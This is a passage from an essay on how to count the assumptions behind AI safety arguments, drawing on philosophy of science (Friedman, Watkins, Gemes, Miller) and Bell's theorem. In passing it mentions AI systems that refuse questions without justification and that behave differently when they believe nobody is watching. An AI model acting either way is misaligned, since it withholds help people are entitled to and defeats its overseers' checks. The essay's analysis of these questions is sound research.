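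Before November, people could have disagreed about whether there was only one assumption. Cryptographers had separate names for LWE, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, and Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why the standards should "dance on the ledge" when larger keys would allow less structure. But Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the most practical attacks essentially ignored the structure and treated structured lattices as if they were as hard as generic ones. Someone estimating a system's security from those attacks had little reason to list two assumptions. The distinction became important only after new evidence appeared, which suggests that evidence might determine what to count as a separate assumption.

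Assumptions with different names don't always have separate content. The bibliography of *Beyond LWE* (2026) includes a paper by Abram, Arnon and colleagues titled "Decomposed LWE is equivalent to succinct LWE". A list that named both would contain two assumptions that are either both true or both false.

CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes that depend on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both. A hybrid assumes less than either scheme alone, because it needs only one of the two hardness assumptions to be true. Listing both assumptions gives a count of two, which makes the hybrid look worse than either scheme.

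The testable wording helped. Anthropic gave cryptographers drafts on 16 November, and two weeks later CIRG could state which lattices the attack affected, how the computation it required grew and why it did not break the standards. Nobody could have been that specific about an assumption like "lattice cryptography is sound".

### A testable version of "generalises as intended"

Naor wanted cryptographers to make falsifiable assumptions about people as well as about computing problems, and to prove systems secure on that basis. Someone who wanted to do the same for alignment could replace "the model generalises as intended" with:

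- In a random sample of 2,000 medical questions from the system's first month of use, a majority of three doctors will find a wrong answer or an unjustified refusal in no more than 40.

The new statement specifies the questions, the judges and the threshold. Refusing a question that two of the doctors would have answered is now clearly a failure. If there are 41 failures, the assumption is false, whatever the developers had in mind.

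The new version leaves out much of the original, though. It covers only medicine. It also treats all mistakes alike, so a system that recommended a fatal dose 40 times would pass. And if the system does something catastrophic once in a million questions, the sample has only about a 0.2% chance of containing an example.

Naor had a similar problem with rare products that are easy to factor, and he solved it by letting people search for them. Developers can also pay outsiders to search for the questions a system handles worst. But anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying, whereas the doctors can judge only answers they understand. The original assumption also covered work that no person can check, and how the system behaves when it has evidence that nobody is watching. No sample of medical questions tests either.

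The test doesn't cover everything the safety argument depends on, so its author has to add a second assumption: "If the system passes this test, it will behave as intended everywhere else." The list now has two assumptions instead of one, and the second is as vague as the original. A strict reviewer would reject the second assumption, leaving one that can be tested but isn't enough to support the conclusion that the system is safe.

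## Counting only what separate evidence could support

In the lattice case, new evidence gave cryptographers a reason to list two assumptions where some had listed one. Friedman had proposed a general rule of this kind for scientific laws. Roughly, a statement contains several laws if people can have good enough grounds for each without having good enough grounds for the whole statement.

He needed the rule for his theory that science explains by reducing the number of independent laws. In his main example, the kinetic theory of gases derives the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law of diffusion and the heat capacities of gases from the claim that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. Salmon (1990), in *Scientific Explanation*, describes this as reducing the number of assumptions and points out that the theory of explanation works only if someone can count them.

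Counting takes care even in favourable cases. Roche and Sober note that deriving older laws from mechanics may also require "bridge laws", which connect the terms of one theory with those of another, such as temperature with the motion of molecules. If a physicist replaces two old laws with mechanics but needs a different bridge law for each derivation, the number of laws goes up from two to three.

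### Friedman's definitions

Friedman builds his count in four steps. K stands for the laws that scientists accept at a given time, plus any that follow from them.

1. A claim S is *acceptable independently* of a claim Q if there are sufficient grounds for accepting S that are not also sufficient grounds for accepting Q.
2. A *partition* of S is a set of claims that are together logically equivalent to S, each of which is acceptable independently of S.
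3. S is *K-atomic* if it has no partition.
4. The *K-cardinality* of a set of claims is the smallest number of K-atomic claims that are together equivalent to it.

He admits that he can't say much about what makes one claim acceptable independently of another, but he gives two conditions. If S entails Q, then S is not acceptable independently of Q, because sufficient grounds for S are also sufficient grounds for whatever follows from it. If S is acceptable independently of P, it is also acceptable independently of any claim that entails P.

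Suppose someone joins the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law of falling bodies and Kepler's laws of planetary motion with "and", and calls the result one law. Observations of the planets can be sufficient grounds for Kepler's laws without being sufficient grounds for anything about gases. So Kepler's laws are acceptable independently of the conjunction, and so are the other three parts. The four parts form a partition, so the conjunction isn't K-atomic. Friedman gives its K-cardinality as at least four.

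The definitions also deal with his recipe for splitting any claim S into P and "if P, then S". Suppose S is the laws of mechanics and P is the Boyle-Charles law. Experiments on gases support P. But people would probably believe "if gases obey the Boyle-Charles law, then all bodies obey the laws of mechanics" only because they already accept the laws of mechanics. In that case the conditional isn't acceptable independently of S, so the pair is not a partition.

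Sometimes a conditional does have its own evidence. An example is "if raters recognise good performance on tasks they could do themselves, they recognise it on every task". A psychologist could study whether skill at judging easy work carries over to hard work without finding out whether these particular raters judge easy work well, so the conditional would count as a separate assumption.

This count is well suited to comparing alignment methods because it doesn't depend on how the assumptions are worded. Its definitions rely only on evidence and logical equivalence, so "Everything is F" gets the same count as the three RLHF assumptions it abbreviates, and an author can't change the count by joining two assumptions with "and".

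### Kitcher's objection

Philip Kitcher objected in 1976 that a conjunction can explain things. In his example, which Roche and Sober give, the Boyle-Charles law and the first law of thermodynamics together explain how an ideal gas behaves when it expands without gaining or losing heat. Scientists can accept either law without the other, so their conjunction isn't K-atomic. But Friedman's theory implies that only K-atomic claims explain anything, because a conjunction of separately acceptable laws is equivalent to its parts and so can't reduce the number of laws.

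Roche and Sober think the objection defeats the theory as Friedman stated it, but that a repair can save its central idea. They replace ordinary entailment with "relevant entailment", which requires every non-logical word in the premise to contribute to the conclusion. "Roses are red and snow is white" entails "roses are red", but the conclusion would still follow if you replaced "snow" with "coal", so the entailment is not relevant. In the repaired theory, a law explains only what it relevantly entails. A conjunction of two laws can still explain three others, because two laws replace three, but a conjunction never explains its own parts.

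Gemes (1994), in *Explanation, Unification, & Content*, offered a different repair based on a restricted notion of content. Roche and Sober reply that conjunctions still aren't atomic on his version, so it doesn't answer Kitcher.

Kitcher's example shows that two laws can jointly explain a third. Friedman's definitions still correctly count them as two, but he was wrong to conclude that laws that count as two can't jointly explain another.

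In *Explanatory Unification and Causal Structure*, Kitcher (1989) turned to counting patterns of argument, which are arguments with some of their words replaced by blanks. He says that science unifies by deriving many conclusions from few patterns. But patterns can also be broad or narrow. With enough blanks, one pattern fits every argument, and with none it fits only one. Kitcher therefore also considers how strict the patterns are, and he allows that there may sometimes be no definite answer about how to weigh strictness against the number of patterns.

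### Two claims and two experiments

Roche and Sober use probability to make "sufficient grounds" precise. Evidence is sufficient for accepting a claim if, given that evidence, the claim's probability is above a threshold c. They assume that c is at least 50% and less than 100%, but don't choose a value. Friedman's two conditions then follow from the rules of probability. For example, if S entails Q, then Q is at least as probable as S, so if S is above the threshold given some evidence, Q is too.

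Under this rule, an alignment assumption is one unit if no evidence could justify accepting part of it without justifying the whole. The assumption "the training signal is accurate" combines A (the raters are good judges) and B (the reward model accurately reflects their judgments).

Suppose A and B are independent and each starts at 50%. In experiment 1, a team compares the raters' verdicts with those of experts, and a good result raises A to 95%. In experiment 2, the team checks the reward model against ratings it hasn't seen, and a good result raises B to 90%. Neither result affects the other claim. With a threshold of 80%, the counts are:

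| Evidence in hand | A | B | A and B | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 25% | 1 |
| Experiment 1 | 95% | 50% | 47.5% | 1 |
| Experiment 2 | 50% | 90% | 45% | 1 |
| Both | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 2 |

Once the team has both results, it can accept A based on experiment 1 alone, which leaves the bundle at 47.5%. It can likewise accept B based on experiment 2 alone. So A and B form a partition, and the bundle counts as two assumptions.

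After experiment 1 alone, the team has good evidence for A, but the count is still one because a partition needs separate grounds for every part and nobody has any for B. Awkwardly, this means that if an argument needs sixteen well-tested assumptions and one that nobody can test separately, all seventeen can count as a single unit. Amending the rule to count each separately supported part, plus one for whatever is left, would give seventeen here and two after experiment 1.

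Changing the threshold also changes the count. At 96%, neither experiment provides enough evidence for the claim it tests, so the bundle counts as one again. A more cautious reader therefore finds fewer assumptions in the same proposal. At 88%, the count is two. Oddly, the team may then accept A and may accept B, but may not accept "A and B", which is only 85.5% likely. Roche and Sober mention this general problem, known as the lottery paradox, and say that Friedman can avoid it by assuming that every claim in K is above the threshold. A safety argument can't assume this, because the reader wants to know whether all its assumptions together are probable enough.

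The threshold can bring back the artificial splitting that Friedman wanted to prevent. Let S again be the claim that raters recognise good performance on every task, and P the claim that they do so on tasks they could do themselves. Suppose a small study makes S 75% likely and P 85% likely, and a larger study later raises the probability of S to 95%. After the small study, the chance that P is true and S is false is 85% − 75% = 10%, so "if P, then S" is 90% likely.

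- With a threshold of 70%, the small study is sufficient for S and therefore for both pieces. Neither piece has support without the whole, so S counts as one.
- At 80%, the small study is sufficient for P and for the conditional, but not for S. The pair is now a partition, and S counts as two.
- At 92%, the small study is sufficient for nothing and the larger one is sufficient for everything, so S counts as one again.

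Nobody has studied the conditional separately in this example. Friedman could object that the small study supports the conditional only by supporting S. But a claim's probability doesn't show why the claim is likely, so the rule could exclude the pair only if it also depended on the reasons for accepting a claim.

### Newton's law before and after Cavendish

Salmon doubts that any fundamental law is K-atomic. He divides Newton's law of gravitation into three parts:

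- Any two bodies of astronomical size attract each other according to the law. The motions of the planets and the moon support this.
- A body of astronomical size and a smaller one do so too. Newton's falling apple supports this.
- Any two smaller bodies also do so. The evidence is Henry Cavendish's experiment, which used a sensitive balance to measure the attraction between lead balls.

In Newton's lifetime, nobody had measured the attraction between two objects in a laboratory. People accepted the third part of his law because they accepted the whole law, so the law counted as one unit. After Cavendish measured that attraction, each part had its own evidence, and the law counted as three units even though Newton's claim about gravity hadn't changed.

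Salmon also pointed out to Friedman that any law of the form "all F are G" can be divided, using some property H, into "all F that are H are G" and "all F that are not H are G". Roche and Sober quote Friedman's reply that people would generally accept the halves only because they follow from the law. He said that if people had tested each half directly, the law would be "just a summary of what we already know" and wouldn't explain the halves. Salmon thought this made atomicity too subjective. Roche and Sober agree, and add that the reply contradicts Friedman's own theory, under which a law explains a consequence only if people can accept the consequence independently of the law.

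Their main new objection is also about evidence. If you have separate evidence for two laws and for a third law that entails both, Friedman's theory implies that the third law explains the other two for you. But it doesn't explain them for your twin, who has evidence only for the third law. Whether one law explains another shouldn't depend on what anybody has observed, since physical causes were at work long before scientists gathered evidence about them.

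A similar objection applies to counting assumptions. A reviewer who has seen a company's unpublished test results may count two assumptions where an outsider counts one in the same safety argument. If the count is meant to measure what the method presupposes, at least one of them must be wrong. The objection is weaker if the count only guides research planning, because a team deciding how many experiments it can run in parallel needs to know which claims it can currently test separately.

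### Any possible evidence

Roche and Sober try to avoid this dependence by considering all possible evidence instead of the evidence people have. They call S acceptable independently of Q if some possible evidence, with some assignment of probabilities, would put S above the threshold and leave Q at or below it. Under this definition, you and your twin get the same answer, and so do readers with different thresholds.

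But they prove that, on this definition, S is acceptable independently of Q whenever S does not entail Q. The test is now purely logical, and almost every split passes it. "The raters recognise good performance" divides into a claim about weekdays and a claim about weekends, because one can imagine evidence that supports the weekday claim alone. The weekday claim then divides into claims about mornings and afternoons. No general claim is atomic, so Friedman's theory would imply that general laws explain nothing.

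When the possible cases are fixed and finite, the rule does give a number. It can divide every claim except those that exclude only one case, so it always produces the longest irredundant list. For "A and B and C", that list has seven assumptions, or fourteen if someone adds the irrelevant question about the internet.

Roche and Sober also try requiring that evidence raise a claim's probability as well as put it above the threshold. This requirement allows still more splits, because it makes any two claims that aren't logically equivalent acceptable independently of each other. It also violates both of Friedman's conditions.

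A compromise would be to count by the evidence that researchers could gather with existing methods. Alignment needs something like this because an assumption is, by definition, a claim that the safety argument doesn't establish. A rule based only on existing evidence could count all seventeen of debate's assumptions as one, since much of the necessary evidence doesn't exist. Under the compromise, one assumption becomes several when somebody works out how to test its parts separately. For example, debate's assumption that human input is good enough counts as two. Researchers can study human judges without building the AI model that stands in for them, and they can compare the model's verdicts with people's without knowing whether the people are right.

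Under this compromise, someone still has to set a threshold for which experiments count as feasible. Existing methods allow both a study that would take a week and one that would take ten years and a billion dollars.

### Does this favour poorly studied methods?

A count that uses only evidence in hand can rise as that evidence becomes more favorable. In the table, the bundle counts as one assumption before any testing, when it is 25% likely, and as two after both experiments have gone well, when it is 85.5% likely. A ranking that prefers fewer assumptions would therefore move RLHF down after results that make its assumptions more likely to be true.

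Crossing assumptions off the list once the evidence for them is sufficient can hide how uncertain the safety argument still is. Doing so fits the definition of an assumption, because the argument can now cite the evidence. With a threshold of 80%, this rule would remove A and B after both experiments. But it would also remove ten independent assumptions at 90% each, leaving an argument with no listed assumptions and only about a 35% chance that everything it depends on is true.

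Counting assumptions by the evidence researchers could gather is fairer to careful teams. Once the team that caught tired raters approving long answers publishes its test, anyone can run it. A less careful team that proposes the same version of RLHF therefore gets the same count.

The bias remains between different methods, though. People have used RLHF for years and know many ways to test its parts. ARC's plan depends partly on tools that nobody has built, so researchers can't yet test separately whether those tools would correct an estimate and whether training against the estimate would remove the catastrophic behaviour. Those two claims count as one assumption until somebody builds the tools, which gives ARC's plan a lower count.

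## Dividing assumptions by their logical form

Unlike a count based on evidence, a count based only on the logical form of the assumptions would not change with new experiments, and anyone could check it by reasoning alone. Philosophers of science have looked for a rule that would give such a count, which they call "natural axiomatization". The rule would pick, from all the equivalent ways of writing a theory as a list of axioms, the one with a single axiom for each of the theory's parts.

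Their main reason was to work out what evidence supports. On a simple account of confirmation, an observation supports any theory that predicts it. Gemes (1993), in *Hypothetico-Deductivism, Content, and The Natural Axiomatization of Theories*, points out that the earth's elliptical orbit would then confirm the theory that all planets travel in elliptical orbits and are made of green cheese. The orbit should support only the part about orbits, because the prediction follows without the part about cheese. But this answer only works if the theory has definite parts.

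John Watkins wanted definite parts for another reason, which was to check whether a theory is "organically fertile". In *Science and Scepticism* (1984), he asked that theories meet this condition, which holds when the whole theory has more testable consequences than its parts have separately.

### Watkins's five conditions

Watkins proposed five conditions for a natural axiomatization, which Gemes sets out. Each condition blocks a different trick.

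1. Independence: no axiom follows from the others. This blocks padding, such as "A; B; A and B".
2. Non-redundancy: no axiom contains idle words. This blocks "the raters are good judges, and every answer is either long or not long", where "long" does no work. Gemes adds that each axiom has to meet this condition separately, because another axiom on the list might make a real claim about length.
3. Segregation: purely theoretical claims, about things such as electrons, get their own axioms where possible. This blocks "gases consist of moving molecules, and balloons swell in the sun".
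4. Wajsberg's requirement, which takes its name from the logician Mordchaj Wajsberg: no axiom contains, as a component, a claim that the theory already implies. This blocks Friedman's pair, P and "if P, then S", because the conditional contains P. It blocks the odd version of the theory about Sydney's harbour bridge for the same reason.
5. Decomposition: if a longer finite list is equivalent and meets the other four conditions, use the longer list. This blocks joining axioms with "and".

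The decomposition condition always asks for the longest list available, so the other four have to stop people from lengthening lists artificially.

### Oddie's four axioms

Graham Oddie showed in 1989 that they don't. He used abstract letters, but an example about RLHF can have the same form. Suppose the safety argument for a medical chatbot assumes that:

- A doctor rates every medical answer.
- Every answer that a doctor rates gets the right rating.

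An answer can be medical or not, its rater can be a doctor or not, and the rating can be right or wrong. That makes eight kinds of answer, and the two assumptions exclude four of them. Oddie's trick is to write a separate axiom for each excluded kind.

| Excluded kind of answer | Original assumption that excludes it | New axiom that excludes it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, no doctor, right rating | A doctor rates every medical answer | A doctor rates every medical answer that gets the right rating |
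| Medical, no doctor, wrong rating | A doctor rates every medical answer | A doctor rates every medical answer that gets a wrong rating |
| Medical, doctor, wrong rating | Every answer that a doctor rates gets the right rating | No doctor rates a medical answer that gets a wrong rating |
| Not medical, doctor, wrong rating | Every answer that a doctor rates gets the right rating | No doctor rates a non-medical answer that gets a wrong rating |

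The four new axioms are together equivalent to the original two, and none follows from the other three. None contains a complete claim that the theory implies, so all four meet Wajsberg's requirement. The decomposition condition then requires the list of four and rules out the natural list of two. Watkins's rule therefore leads to one assumption for each excluded case, as in the list of seven for RLHF.

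Wajsberg's requirement also fails to rule out some odd lists that have no more items than the natural one. For example, it allows "every rater who skips the training makes mistakes; no rater makes mistakes", although the obvious way to write this theory is "no rater skips the training; no rater makes mistakes".

Elie Zahar proposed a stricter requirement in 1991. In the simplified form Gemes gives in *Content & Watkins' Account of Natural Axiomatizations*, it forbids any axiom that can be reworded, using only its own terms, so that it contains a claim the theory already implies. The first of the four new axioms can be reworded as "if an answer gets the right rating, then, if it is medical, a doctor rates it". That sentence ends with the original assumption about medical answers, so Zahar's rule excludes the axiom. It excludes the other three in the same way.

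But Gemes found that Zahar's rule also breaks up laws that ought to stay whole. "Force equals mass times acceleration" would have to become two axioms, that force is never less than mass times acceleration and that it is never more. If physicists discovered that force is always greater, they would have refuted Newton's law yet confirmed one of its two axioms. Watkins's original version has this problem too. Both versions also forbid the axiom "there is a body in this region with a strong gravitational pull", because it contains the claim that there is a body in this region. Astronomers sometimes need such an axiom to explain an irregular orbit.

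### What counts as part of a theory

Gemes replaces Wajsberg's requirement with the demand that every axiom be part of the theory's content. Most philosophers of science, including Rudolf Carnap and Karl Popper, had counted everything a theory implies as part of its content. On that view, strangely, evidence that refutes a theory can also prove part of it. For example, "all ravens are black" implies "all ravens are black, or Abe is a white raven". Finding that Abe is a white raven refutes the theory but proves that consequence.

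Gemes's simplest definition avoids this. A consequence of a theory is a *content part* if every stronger consequence of the theory uses at least one new word, not counting logical words such as "and", "if" and "every". The sentence about Abe is not a content part because "all ravens are black" is stronger and uses no new words.

Oddie's axioms fail too. "A doctor rates every medical answer that gets the right rating" uses three terms: medical, doctor-rated and rightly rated. The theory implies the stronger claim that a doctor rates every medical answer, which uses only the first two. The second axiom in the table fails because of the same claim, and the last two fail because of the stronger claim that every answer a doctor rates gets the right rating. The original assumptions pass. With only the terms "medical" and "doctor-rated", for example, the theory implies nothing stronger than that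 a doctor rates every medical answer.

Gemes uses a more elaborate definition in the published version of the paper. Roughly, a claim is a content part of a theory only if, however we settle the questions the claim is about so that it is true, we can settle the theory's remaining questions so that the whole theory is true. The first of Oddie's axioms only concerns right ratings, so it is consistent with a medical answer that no doctor rates and that gets a wrong rating. But no further facts about that answer could make the whole theory true, so this definition also excludes the axiom.

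The new requirement keeps Newton's law whole, because "force is never less than mass times acceleration" uses the same terms as the law and is weaker. It also gives a definite answer for the three RLHF assumptions A, B and C:

- The list of seven fails. Each item, such as "if A and B, then C", uses all three terms, and "A and B and C" is stronger.
- The list "A; A and B are both true or both false; B and C are both true or both false" fails, because "A and B" is stronger than its second item.
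- The lists "A and B and C" and "A and B; C" contain only content parts, but the decomposition condition requires a longer list.
- The list "A; B; C" passes.

The answer is therefore three, and an irrelevant question about the internet doesn't change it. This is the best result so far for anyone who hopes to count assumptions, but it depends on the decomposition condition. Gemes's own 1993 definition had no such condition, because confirmation doesn't depend on whether two good axioms are joined with "and".

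Even with all five conditions, the rule can fix how many assumptions there are without fixing which ones they are. Suppose an argument assumes that the raters, the reward model and a panel of experts always give the same verdict. Two assumptions are enough, but there are three equally good pairs:

- The raters agree with the model, and the model agrees with the experts.
- The raters agree with the model, and the raters agree with the experts.
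- The raters agree with the experts, and the model agrees with the experts.

If the experts disagree with both of the others, one assumption is false in each of the first two pairs, but both are false in the last pair.

### Laconic justifications

Computer scientists have a method for reducing axioms to the parts a conclusion depends on. In computing, an ontology is a file of formal statements about some subject, such as diseases and their symptoms, and a program called a reasoner draws conclusions from it. When a conclusion looks wrong, the editors want to know which statements produced it. A *justification* is a set of statements from which the conclusion follows, but would no longer follow if any statement were removed.

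But the statements may be bundles. Suppose an ontology contains:

- Every penguin is a bird that eats fish.
- Every bird has feathers and lays eggs.

The justification for "every penguin lays eggs" includes both statements, although the parts about fish and feathers are irrelevant. In 2008, Matthew Horridge, Bijan Parsia and Ulrike Sattler defined *laconic* justifications, which contain no superfluous parts. Here the laconic justification is "every penguin is a bird" and "every bird lays eggs". Their algorithm breaks statements into smaller pieces and weakens them where it can, for example from "exactly four wheels" to "at least one wheel". It then searches for sets of pieces that are just sufficient for the conclusion.

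They tested the method on published ontologies and found that it ran in a reasonable time. In half of the ontologies, some conclusions had more laconic justifications than ordinary ones. This can happen when a statement bundles several claims and one of the reasons for a conclusion is not counted separately. Suppose one statement says that every penguin is a bird and lays eggs, and another says that every bird lays eggs. The only ordinary justification for "every penguin lays eggs" is the statement about penguins, because it is sufficient alone. But there are two laconic justifications. One is that every penguin lays eggs, and the other is that every penguin is a bird and every bird lays eggs. Some other ontologies had fewer laconic justifications than ordinary ones, which can happen when several bundles contain the same part needed for the conclusion.

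This method suits safety arguments better than Watkins's in one respect, because a laconic justification keeps only what the conclusion needs, while Watkins wanted to divide up a whole theory. But somebody would first have to translate the safety argument from English into a formal language, and the algorithm can only separate ideas that the chosen terms distinguish. If the ontology's editors had used a single undefined term for birds that eat fish, the algorithm could not have removed the condition about eating fish.

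### Hot, rainy and windy

Gemes's rule also depends on vocabulary, since applying it means finding which consequences a theory has in given words. David Miller published the best-known example of this kind of dependence in 1974, in a debate about how close false theories are to the truth. Pavel Tichý had proposed measuring this closeness by, roughly, counting a theory's errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) gives Miller's reply.

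Suppose that the weather is in fact hot, rainy and windy. One forecast is "cold, rainy and windy", which has one error. Another is "cold, dry and still", which has three. Miller now introduces two new words:

- The weather is *Minnesotan* if it is hot and rainy, or neither.
- The weather is *Arizonan* if it is hot and windy, or neither.

The actual weather is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Cold, rainy and windy weather is not Minnesotan, because it is rainy but not hot, and not Arizonan, because it is windy but not hot. Cold, dry and still weather is both Minnesotan and Arizonan.

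| Forecast | Errors about hot, rainy, windy | Same forecast in the new words | Errors about hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best and worst forecasts have swapped places. The new words can't be called more complicated just because their definitions mention two kinds of weather. Somebody who grew up with them could define the old words in the same form, with "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither", and "windy" as "hot and Arizonan, or neither".

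The same thing happens with the RLHF assumptions. Suppose the raters are poor judges, so A is false, but B and C are true. The list "A; B; C" then contains one false assumption, while the equivalent list "A; A and B are both true or both false; A and C are both true or both false" contains three. Gemes's rule excludes the second list only because A, B and C are the basic terms. If the basic terms were A and two new words for the other items on the second list, the rule would allow the second list and exclude the first.

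In these examples there are three items in either vocabulary. A change of vocabulary can also change the number. Go back to the two assumptions about doctors, and define:

- An answer is *regular* if it breaks neither assumption. That is, if it is medical, a doctor rates it, and if a doctor rates it, it gets the right rating.
- An answer is *marked* if a doctor rates it and it is medical, or if no doctor rates it and it gets the right rating.

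"Doctor-rated", "regular" and "marked" can describe everything that the old terms can. For instance, an answer is medical if it is both doctor-rated and marked, or if it is neither doctor-rated nor regular. In the new vocabulary, the whole theory is "every answer is regular", which Gemes's rule counts as one assumption. The original two become:

- Every answer that no doctor rates is regular.
- Every answer that a doctor rates is regular.

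The rule excludes both because "every answer is regular" is stronger and uses no extra terms. Someone who thinks in the new vocabulary would see the natural pair as an artificial split, like dividing a claim about raters into one about weekdays and one about weekends.

### Are some vocabularies better?

Most people would reply that "rainy" is a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" is not. Some philosophers defend this view by arguing that certain words "carve reality at the joints", much as Lewis did with his perfectly natural properties. David Armstrong thought that mature science would identify these words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an objection: until we know which words are privileged, we can't even estimate which of two theories is closer to the truth. Suppose you learn only that it is raining. If the right words are "hot", "rainy" and "windy", then "cold,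 rainy and windy" must have one error fewer than "cold, dry and windy". With Miller's words it may have one more, as it does in the table. The objection would fail if we could also learn from evidence which features are real, perhaps by finding out which ones cause things.

This reply seems right about the weather. A barometer reading or a wet street is connected with rain, but nothing responds to Minnesotan weather except through heat and rain. The reply helps less with safety arguments. "Regular" is plainly a contrived term, but "the training signal is accurate" and "the raters are good judges and the reward model is faithful" are not. An engineer could reasonably treat signal accuracy as a basic property and measure it directly, by comparing the reward model's scores with experts' verdicts. Under Gemes's rule, the engineer would then count one assumption, while someone who starts from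 raters and reward models would count two.

Tichý replied differently, by denying that the two weather vocabularies are translations of each other. He thought a possibility's identity depends partly on which other possibilities are close to it. Described with "hot", "rainy" and "windy", the possibility "cold, rainy and windy" differs from the actual weather in one respect, while its supposed translation into Miller's words differs in every respect. So, Tichý argued, the forecasts can't mean the same thing, and there is no contradiction in giving them different numbers of errors. The drawback is that two groups of forecasters could look at the same sky, make what seems to be the same prediction, and have no common standard for judging how wrong they were.

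Raclavský, in *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude*, accepts that error counts are relative to a system of concepts and that no system is privileged. He thinks it absurd for Miller to demand that the counts stay the same across systems, since nobody expects a distance to be the same number in metres and in yards. But this comparison leaves out the troubling part of Miller's example, which is that switching from "rainy" to "Minnesotan" reverses the order of the forecasts. A change of units never changes which of two distances is shorter.

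If Raclavský is right, one can still count assumptions within an agreed vocabulary, but alignment proposals rarely share one. The safety argument for debate uses terms such as "equilibrium" and "stability", while ARC's plan uses "estimator" and "advice". Applying Gemes's rule to each in its own terms would give two counts that nobody has a reason to compare. Someone could first translate both arguments into common terms, but the counts would then depend on the terms they chose.

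### Splitting the locality assumption in Bell's theorem

Physicists and philosophers have had a long dispute over how to split one assumption, even though both sides write it in the same symbols. It concerns a theorem that John Bell published in 1964. A source sends two photons to distant laboratories. Alice chooses a setting A for her polariser and gets an outcome a, which is + or −, while Bob chooses B and gets b. Let λ stand for the complete state of the pair when it leaves the source. The theorem's main assumption, called factorizability, is that

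P(a, b | A, B, λ) = P(a | A, λ) · P(b | B, λ),

where the upright bar means "given". In other words, any connection between the outcomes comes from the state in which the photons started out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem* (2004) shows that if λ is independent of the settings, factorizability limits a certain combination of correlations to 2. Quantum mechanics predicts values up to 2√2, or about 2.83. Experiments agree with quantum mechanics, and physicists closed the two main experimental loopholes in 2015. Most people in the field keep the assumption about settings and conclude that factorizability is false.

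Factorizability also means that once Alice's setting and λ are known, Bob's setting and outcome provide no further information about her outcome, and the same holds with Alice and Bob exchanged. Getting from P(a | A, B, b, λ) to P(a | A, λ) therefore requires dropping both b and B, which can be done in either order.

Jarrett (1984), in *On the Physical Significance of the Locality Conditions in the Bell Arguments*, split factorizability into "completeness" and "locality". Abner Shimony later gave a similar pair the names that most people now use:

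- Outcome independence (drop b first): P(a | A, B, b, λ) = P(a | A, B, λ)
- Parameter independence (then drop B): P(a | A, B, λ) = P(a | A, λ)

Tim Maudlin dropped them in the other order in 1994. Seevinck (2008), in *Parts and Wholes*, gives his conditions, which Maudlin called P2 and P1:

- P2 (drop B first): P(a | A, B, b, λ) = P(a | A, b, λ)
- P1 (then drop b): P(a | A, b, λ) = P(a | A, λ)

Each condition also has a version with Alice and Bob exchanged. Maudlin stated without proof that P1 and P2 together are equivalent to factorizability, and Seevinck proved that they imply it. Maudlin remarked that one could just as well call P1 "outcome independence" and P2 "parameter independence".

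To see which conditions quantum mechanics violates, we can take the quantum state as λ. For a standard pair of entangled photons, the outcomes match with probability cos²(A − B), where A − B is the angle between the polarisers, so they always match if the polarisers are parallel and never if they are perpendicular. Each photon separately gives + half the time, whatever the settings.

- Parameter independence holds, because Alice's chance of + is 50% whatever setting Bob chooses.
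- Outcome independence fails. With parallel polarisers, her chance rises from 50% to 100% once you know that Bob got +.
- P2 fails. If you know that Bob got +, her chance is 100% if his polariser is parallel to hers and 0% if it is perpendicular, so his setting matters.
- P1 depends on how Bob chooses. If he tosses a fair coin between parallel and perpendicular, then knowing his outcome but not his setting leaves her chance at 50%, and P1 holds. If he chooses parallel 90% of the time, her chance is 90%, and P1 fails.

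According to Jarrett's split, then, quantum mechanics violates the condition about outcomes. According to Maudlin, it violates the condition about settings.

People drew large conclusions from this difference. Jarrett argued that violating his locality condition would in principle allow faster-than-light signals, which relativity forbids, so he concluded that completeness was the condition that failed. Shimony concluded that quantum mechanics and relativity could coexist peacefully, because there was no "action at a distance", only what he called "passion at a distance". But with Maudlin's split, the same theory and experiments seem to show a dependence on distant settings. Martin Jones and Robert Clifton also argued in 1993 that violating either of Jarrett's conditions would allow signals if, and only if, experimenters had enough control over the relevant variables.

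Seevinck thinks Maudlin's split is unnatural, because testing P1 and P2 requires a probability for each of Bob's settings and quantum mechanics doesn't provide one. Näger (2018), in *A Stronger Bell Argument for (Some Kind of) Parameter Dependence*, answers a similar worry by pointing out that random number generators usually choose the settings in modern experiments, so the probabilities are well defined. The photon example suggests that both are partly right. Whether P1 holds depends on the generator, but P2 fails as long as Bob sometimes uses a parallel setting and sometimes a perpendicular one.

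Näger sides with Maudlin for a further reason. He sorts the possible theories into 32 classes, according to which variables each outcome depends on. A theory can reproduce the experimental results only if at least one outcome depends on both settings, in a sense he makes precise. It isn't enough for one outcome to depend on the other. He calls Jarrett's analysis correct if taken literally, but misleading.

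It is also unclear whether these are two separate assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they differ in what supports them, since parameter independence follows from the ban on faster-than-light causes, while outcome independence also needs the principle that correlated events have a common cause if neither causes the other. But *Bell on Bell's theorem* (2015) quotes Michael Seevinck and Jos Uffink, who argue that both conditions follow from local causality and use the same notions of locality and causality. If they are right, the split divides an assumption that physicists had a single reason to accept.

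*How the Quantum Sorites Phenomenon Strengthens the Bell Argument* (2026) derives a contradiction from parameter independence without assuming outcome independence. It does assume the quantum predictions for a chain of experiments, the usual condition on measurement settings, and that knowing the hidden variables λ improves on those predictions. Ordinary quantum mechanics avoids the contradiction because it has no such λ, but a theory that has one can't keep parameter independence by giving up outcome independence.

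Bohmian mechanics, a hidden-variable theory that makes the same predictions as quantum mechanics, gives every particle a definite position. If λ includes the positions, parameter independence fails. Outcome independence holds, because λ and the settings determine the outcomes and Bob's outcome adds no information. But as Seevinck points out, if λ is only the quantum state and one averages over the positions, parameter independence holds and outcome independence fails. So even people who accept both Bohmian mechanics and Jarrett's split will disagree about which assumption is false if they include different amounts of detail in λ.

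## Weighting assumptions by how much they claim

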